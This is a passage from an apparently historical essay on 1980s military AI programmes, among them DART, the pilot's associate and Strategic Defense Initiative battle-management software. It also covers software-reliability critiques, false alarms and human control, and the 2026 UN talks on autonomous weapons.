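| KRS, ten groups of missions | About 20–75 minutes | 10–15 minutes | Developers' estimate |
| TEMPLAR, daily air order | About 12 hours | 2–4 hours | Projection |
| AirLand, corps battle plan | 3 days | 2 hours | Goal |

The most impressive saving was only a DARPA promise. Even so, a tenfold saving mattered a lot to the Pearl Harbor headquarters, which had to repeat the work whenever ships broke down or plans changed. None of these figures measures whether the resulting plans were better.

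### The DART claim

The most famous planning aid of the period was the Dynamic Analysis and Replanning Tool, or DART. DARPA funded it, and the companies BBN and ISX developed it with an Air Force laboratory. DART checked whether the available transport could carry out a plan for moving troops and equipment, and planners could quickly change the plan and check it again. The developers built a prototype in eight weeks, and the US Transportation Command received it in 1991, around the start of Operation Desert Storm in the Gulf War. Planners used it to help plan the movement of forces from Europe to Saudi Arabia.

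DART is often said to have saved, by 1995, as much money as DARPA had spent on AI research in 30 years. This is possible but unproven. DARPA was spending tens of millions of dollars a year on AI by the late 1980s, so the 30-year total was probably hundreds of millions. Accounts of DART's first use usually give a vaguer figure of millions saved. A better plan could save an army far more than that on transport, but any total depends on a guess about what the same movements would have cost without DART. DART clearly became useful very quickly, but the claim that it repaid 30 years of research shouldn't be relied on without a published calculation.

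### Why the planning aids did better

The successful systems had easier inputs. A ship's readiness report or a list of aircraft at a base is already in words and numbers, which rules can use directly. The land vehicle had to find a road in a picture, and the pilot's associate had to recognise a manoeuvre from changing positions. The planning aids could also draw on experts, since staff officers assigned ships and aircraft every day. If the advice was poor, an officer had time to notice and ignore it.

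The Defense Science Board's *Military Applications of New-Generation Computing Technologies* (1984) compared a typical laboratory demonstration, which had 100 rules and a day to answer, with a life-or-death application, which would need 10,000 rules and have to answer in one second. The board also warned that writing the rules might cost more than everything else combined. Its members could not agree on how soon such applications would arrive.

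John Retelle, DARPA's first manager for the pilot's associate, understood the problem early. Another 1986 paper in the AGARD proceedings, which he co-wrote, noted that existing expert systems usually had fewer than 1,000 rules, did not work in real time and needed a lot of help from their users. It concluded that AI would be hardest to build in the areas where pilots needed it most, because those areas involved decisions made in seconds, under stress and with uncertain information.

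Brachman and colleagues put more weight on integration. They think intelligence comes from abilities that work closely together, and that connecting good components with ordinary engineering methods does not produce it. The conflicting advice in Lockheed's cockpit supports their view. The Navy's success also supports it in a way, because in 1987 the Pacific Fleet was using only one of its five expert systems and had not yet had to reconcile their outputs. But integration can't be the whole explanation, because even with a perfect plan and goal graph, the pilot's associate could not have predicted the geometry of a dogfight.

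A lack of money is a weaker explanation. According to Roland and Shiman, some insiders blamed the 1986 budget cuts for the programme's disappointing results. The cuts fell mainly on new computer designs, whose budget dropped from nearly $40 million to less than $25 million between January and August. The AI budget fell only from $21.5 million to $19.8 million, and rose to $22.9 million the following year. The battle management programme also never got the parallel computers it expected, yet the Pacific Fleet's system still worked. More money might have made the pilot's associate faster, but most of the missing methods its managers listed were for things nobody knew how to do.

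The Good Science Project credits the Navy's close involvement, and the room at Pearl Harbor surely helped. But the Air Force was also an enthusiastic customer. The Navy's task made good development practice easier, because the fleet's staff could test a program on an isolated computer more safely than any fighter squadron could have tested an unfinished pilot's associate.

It is also unclear how much AI the useful systems contained. The *Carl Vinson* system continued earlier work by Allen Newell, one of the founders of AI, on software for running an aircraft carrier. Newell told a colleague that this earlier software contained no AI.

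### Later aircraft and command systems

In the late 1990s DARPA tried again with the Command Post of the Future, which the Army later adopted as its command-and-control system. The first design included automated planning and reasoning, speech and gestures. After repeated trials with military users, the developers made the system useful by removing much of the machine intelligence and reducing it to a set of shared displays on which commanders could work together.

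In April 2025 NATO announced that it had bought the Maven Smart System from the American company Palantir. The system uses AI to combine intelligence from many sources and to support targeting and planning, which covers some of what DARPA wanted for a carrier group in 1983.

The US Air Force has since tested AI that flies the aircraft instead of only advising the pilot. In 2023 AI software flew a modified F-16 in practice dogfights against a crewed one, with safety pilots on board. Some of that software had learned to fight in simulators, so programmers did not have to write rules for every manoeuvre. In 2025 the Air Force began flight tests of two uncrewed fighters, the YFQ-42A and YFQ-44A, which are meant to accompany crewed aircraft and take orders from their pilots.

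## The dangers: unreliable software, faster battle and accidental war

Din's warnings of control failure and accidental war match two arguments from the American debate of the mid-1980s. The first was about whether anybody could write dependable software for missile defence, the subject of Herbert Lin's chapter. The second was that faster machines leave less time for decisions, until people no longer take part in them. This second argument bears on Alex Andrew's chapter about human and machine intelligence in conflict and Randolph Nikutta's about the automated tactical battlefield.

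### Ten million lines of code

In March 1983 President Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative, a research programme on shooting down nuclear missiles, which the press called Star Wars. An intercontinental missile flies for about half an hour. Its engines burn for the first few minutes, the boost phase. The warheads then coast through space, perhaps among decoys, and fall through the atmosphere. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Fast Track For C3I* described plans for "battle managers", computer systems that would each run one phase of the defence. Each was to assess the attack, receive authority to fire, fight its part of the battle and pass on its information.

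Air Force captain Gozzo described the computing the Strategic Defense Initiative would need in *Applications of Artificial Intelligence to the Strategic Defense Initiative* (1985). The system would filter large amounts of sensor data, assign sensors and weapons to targets, and report to commanders outside the defence. Published estimates put the software at nearly ten million lines of code, and an industry association expected the control systems to be three to five times more complex than any then operating. Defense Department staff whom Gozzo interviewed named expert systems among the most useful AI techniques for the job. Even the general in charge of the initiative, James Abrahamson, had serious concerns about the structure of the software.

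Lin had written about the subject before Din's book appeared. According to its catalogue entry, *Software for ballistic missile defense* (Lin, 1985) replaced a widely circulated draft whose title raised the question of whether the problem was insoluble. The final title was more neutral, but Lin still warned that reliable software might be impossible in *The Development of Software for Ballistic-Missile Defense*, published in Scientific American that December.

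The best-known critic was David Parnas, a software engineer who had long advised the US Navy. In 1985 the missile defence organisation put Parnas on a panel that was to identify the computer science problems it had to solve. Parnas wrote eight short papers on them and resigned. The core of the software argument has four steps:

1. The program has to recognise Soviet warheads and decoys, but its designers can only guess what these will look like and how they will behave.
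2. Nobody can stage a realistic test, with thousands of missiles in the air and nuclear explosions blinding the sensors.
3. The first real use is therefore also the first real test, and it's over in half an hour. Programmers cannot find an error, correct it and try again.
4. The opponent can study the defence for years and design an attack to defeat it.

Ordinary software becomes reliable largely because people use it, complain and get it fixed. DARPA's 1983 plan describes a radar that was outwitted and that programmers needed several days to correct. The delay was tolerable in that war, but a correction that slow would be useless in a nuclear attack.

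Robert Everett, who had helped build America's first computerised air defence system, made a related point as a dissenting member of the Defense Science Board's 1984 study. According to Roland and Shiman, he thought the military needed to understand its problems better more than it needed computer power. Faster computers would not, for example, correct a designer's wrong guess about the decoys.

### Simulated attacks and layers of defence

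The Heritage Foundation's *Meeting the Challenge of SDI Battle Management*, which supported missile defence, proposed exhaustive tests with simulated attacks. The computer would respond to a simulated attack as it would to a real one, so commanders would see how it behaved in battle. Such tests are good at finding programming errors but much worse at finding mistaken assumptions about the enemy, because the people who write the simulated attacks share those assumptions with the people who write the defence software.

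The better reply was that the defence didn't have to be perfect, because it would have several layers. In an invented example, 10,000 warheads face three layers, each of which stops 80 per cent of what reaches it. Only 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.8 per cent, or 80 warheads, get through, so the defence stops more than 99 per cent even though each layer misses one in five.

But that multiplication assumes that the layers fail independently. Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance that some shared error, such as a wrong assumption about decoys, disables all three. The expected number of warheads getting through is then

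0.95 × 80 + 0.05 × 10,000 = 576,

or seven times as many. Nearly all of them come from the one case in which everything fails together. The planned battle managers were to hand their information from one phase to the next, which is efficient and also a route by which an early mistake can spread. Designers could reduce the risk by having different teams write the software for each layer and by letting the layers work alone. They could not remove it, since all the teams would depend on the same intelligence about Soviet missiles.

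The Office of Technology Assessment's *SDI* (1988), written for Congress, was closer to the critics' view and found a significant probability that the defence would fail catastrophically the first time it was used in a real war. Halpern, a programmer with close to fifty years of experience, later called the software case against missile defence flawed, while accepting that programmers would go on making errors. He has a point to the extent that bugs alone don't show a system will fail, since aircraft and telephone exchanges run on imperfect software and mostly work. Missile defence, however, lacks the practice those systems get from regular use.

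Nobody ever built the full system, so the argument never had its test. The nearest thing came in February 1991, when an American Patriot battery in Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, failed to engage an Iraqi Scud missile that killed 28 soldiers. The battery's computer counted time in tenths of a second, and its binary approximation of a tenth was too small by about 0.000000095 seconds. After 100 hours of continuous running, that made

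3,600,000 × 0.000000095 ≈ 0.34 seconds.

A Scud travels more than half a kilometre in that time, so the radar searched the wrong area. The designers had expected Patriot batteries to move often and to run for only a few hours at a time. Programmers had already found the problem and written a correction, but it reached Dhahran the day after the attack. A conventional war lasts long enough for such a correction to help other batteries.

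### A few minutes to decide

Missile defence works best in the boost phase, before a missile releases its warheads, because a single hit then destroys them all. That leaves a few minutes to detect the launch, decide that it's an attack and fire. In 1984 two senators, Paul Tsongas and Joseph Biden, asked administration officials whether a president could be told and make an informed decision in that time. Robert Cooper, DARPA's director, called the question hypothetical. According to Roland and Shiman, Cooper grew irritated as the senators persisted and accused Biden of turning the hearing into a "carnival". Biden replied that he did not want the programme in the hands of a man like Cooper.

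The question was fair, and Cooper answered it poorly. He was in an odd position, because he privately did not believe in Reagan's missile defence either. He later said he had moved as many of DARPA's missile defence technologies as he could into the new organisation to get rid of them.

The Heritage Foundation answered that the system should not start operating without direct authorisation from a military commander. This keeps a person in charge but gives that person no more time to decide. The commander must either decide within a minute or two, based on what the computers report, or give permission in advance, during a crisis, and leave the rest to the computers.

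A false alarm could do worse than make a defence fire at an imaginary missile, because the same warning could also be used to launch a nuclear strike. Gozzo's thesis describes how the United States had linked its warning and intelligence systems to its nuclear forces since 1957, which gained time and made the bombers safer. Some strategists wanted to go further and adopt "launch on warning", which meant firing the country's missiles before the enemy's arrived. Science for the People's *‘Launch On Warning’* gathered objections to the policy. Herbert York, a former director of the Livermore weapons laboratory, thought in 1969 that it was technically workable but feared what it would do after a false alarm. Herbert Scoville, once a deputy director of the CIA, did not think "the fate of the world should depend on computers".

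False alarms are dangerous because real attacks are so rare. Suppose that on a given day the chance of a real attack is one in a million and the chance of a false alarm is one in 10,000. Even if the system never misses an attack, only about one alarm in a hundred is genuine. If engineers made false alarms ten times rarer, one alarm in eleven would be genuine. Most of the protection therefore has to come from people who check alarms against other evidence, and a shorter deadline gives them less time to do so.

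On 9 November 1979, computers at the North American air defence headquarters in Colorado reported an attack by submarine-launched missiles because somebody had mistakenly fed data from a war game into the live system. Fighters took off. Officers checked the radars and satellites directly, found nothing and called off the alert after six minutes. If it had lasted another minute, they would have notified the president, according to Borenstein (1989), in *My life as a NATO collaborator*. The computers could not tell that the attack was simulated, and the Heritage Foundation wanted to base its tests on this same inability.

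### Machines that only advise

Defenders of military AI often replied that their systems would only give advice. The pilot's associate and the Navy's battle management programs did only advise, and an officer at Pearl Harbor had hours to reject a suggestion from the Navy's programs. Nathaniel Borenstein, a computer scientist and pacifist at Carnegie Mellon, doubted that the ability to reject advice would mean much when an officer had only seconds to decide.

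In 1987 NATO invited Borenstein to a workshop in the Bavarian Alps on how people use command computers, where one idea discussed was an intelligent help system. Borenstein imagined an operator with only moments to respond who presses "help" and reads a recommendation to press the red button. If operators always follow such advice, Borenstein argued, the human is hardly more involved than if the computer fired the missiles itself. An expert system makes this worse because it manipulates statements about things it does not understand and cannot detect when its answer is absurd.

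A civilian building such a help system conceded that it was probably more dangerous than a conventional one, "if you were interested in that sort of question". The officers did care about the question and sided with Borenstein. A retired British air commodore told him that most senior commanders deeply distrusted their computers, which required commands such as "DD c=b 27 a16". This bad design gave some protection against blind trust, but Borenstein's own profession was working to fix it.

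But tired and frightened people also make terrible mistakes, and machines may make fewer. In July 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner over the Persian Gulf, killing 290 people. The ship's computers correctly showed the aircraft climbing, but crew members reported that it was descending as if to attack, so a machine that acted on its own data might not have fired.

An opposite case had happened in September 1983, though it became public only in the 1990s. Soviet satellites mistook sunlight on clouds for launches and reported five American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged the report a false alarm, partly because a real attack would not begin with five missiles. The warning system contained no such knowledge about the world.

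These two cases suggest that human and machine judgment together are safer than either alone, if there is time to use both. They don't settle whether people or machines err more often. The crew of the *Vincennes* had only minutes and misread the information they had, which supports the critics' worry about speed at least as much as the defenders' faith in machines.

### The campaign against Strategic Computing

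The most organised opposition came from Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility, which began in 1981 as an electronic discussion group at a Xerox research centre in California. In 1984 three of its members, Severo Ornstein, Brian Smith and Lucy Suchman, published an assessment of the Strategic Computing Initiative. They argued that AI programs, like all computer programs, may act wrongly in situations their designers did not anticipate, so nobody should use them for decisions with devastating consequences. This contradicted DARPA's plan, which had presented AI as the solution to unanticipated situations.

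The group also objected to what it called "killer robots". According to Roland and Shiman, it asked whether the autonomous land vehicle, officially for reconnaissance, would soon become a robot tank, who would program its rules of engagement, and how it would recognise friendly troops, or women and children in its path. The members thought that even researchers who worked only on chips or theories of cognition would end up contributing to such machines.

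Calling AI "full of false promises and hype", as Ornstein did, is consistent with fearing robot armies if the danger is that armed forces will rely on machines that do not work. In the end, the Army did not want DARPA's vehicle.

Jonathan Jacky made a broader case in a chapter of *Computers in Battle* (1987), an American book published the same year as Din's. Jacky later wrote in *Against artificial intelligence in weapons* that the chapter dealt with the strains that arose as DARPA, long a generous sponsor of general computer research, became "militant and politicized". The chapter criticised Pentagon officials for bluster and some computer scientists for evasions. Most computer scientists took DARPA's money anyway. Roland and Shiman add that the campaign against the programme even helped it inside the Pentagon, where officers also imagined walking war machines and liked the idea.

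Critics often treated Strategic Computing as a disguised part of Star Wars. Gizmodo's *DARPA Tried to Build Skynet in the 1980s* quotes Chris Hables Gray, who wrote in 1988 that the missile defence battle manager belonged to Strategic Computing "conceptually (though not administratively)". That seems about right, since both programmes needed large, fast, dependable expert systems, and Cooper had named them both, but they had separate budgets and managers. The suspicion faded as the programmes diverged.

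### Old arguments and learning systems

Some of the criticism was specific to rule-based AI. Borenstein cited a chapter in *Computers in Battle* in which Tom Athanasiou wrote that nobody knew how to write rule-based programs that others could verify. The missing rule that left RAND's war gamers making tables of possible situations was also a problem with rule-based programs. A learning system doesn't depend on a complete list of rules, but it is harder to check, and it will produce an answer for almost any input. It may give no sign that the answer is unreliable, even when the input is quite unlike its training data.

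The argument about missile defence software barely depends on the type of program. A learning system would lack real examples of missile attacks to train on, as it does in nuclear war gaming. Its trainers would have to use simulations, which would reintroduce the mistaken assumptions that limited the Heritage Foundation's tests. An adaptive opponent may be an even bigger problem, because small changes to an image or a signal can make a trained system misclassify it. But learning systems are clearly better than anything available in 1987 where real data are plentiful, as with aircraft or small drones.

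Time pressure applies to every kind of AI, and better AI may increase it. An officer who has seen a program give good advice a thousand times has good reason to trust it and little practice in overruling it. But the program gave that advice in exercises and peacetime, and a real crisis may not resemble them.

SIPRI returned to these dangers in a 2020 report on AI and nuclear risk. The report identified possible benefits in early warning, where learning systems can sort through more sensor data than people can, but warned that such systems are opaque, can fail unpredictably and are open to tampering. It also raised a danger that the software critics of the 1980s had not stressed. A government may feel threatened by what it believes a rival's AI can do, such as find its missile submarines, and put its own forces on higher alert. Even if the belief is wrong, this could lead to accidental war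 without any malfunction.

In the same year, SIPRI and the International Committee of the Red Cross proposed three kinds of limits on autonomous weapons. Governments could restrict the weapon itself, such as its types of target and how long it operates. They could restrict where forces use it, for example by keeping it away from civilians. They could also require people to supervise it and be able to intervene. Borenstein's red button is a reason to rely more on the first two kinds of limits, because they still work when the supervisor has only seconds to act.

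There has been a little political progress on nuclear weapons. In November 2024 President Biden, who was the senator in the 1984 hearing, and China's President Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should control the decision to use them. Their statement doesn't cover the computers those humans would rely on to know whether an attack is under way.

### The talks in Geneva

The three Soviet contributors to Din's book, Kochetkov, Averchev and Sergeev, wrote about AI and disarmament. Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which 128 countries have ratified. On 4 September 2026, after three years of work, a group of government experts adopted a report by consensus. According to a United Nations transcript, the group had agreed on elements of a possible instrument but had left open whether it would be binding.

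António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, had wanted treaty negotiations to begin by the end of the year. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed starting them at a conference in Geneva in November. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that on 21 November the countries at the conference agreed only to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, with no commitment to binding rules. *'You cannot hold a machine accountable'* (Stanciuc, 2026) attributes the outcome to Russia, which blocked formal negotiations. Activists also blamed the United States.

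Most countries supported work towards a treaty, but the convention decides by consensus, so one objection can block it. Activists say drones that can choose and strike targets on their own have already been used in a few places, though not yet on a large scale. Brazil's ambassador, Frederico Meyer, complained that technology was moving faster than diplomacy.
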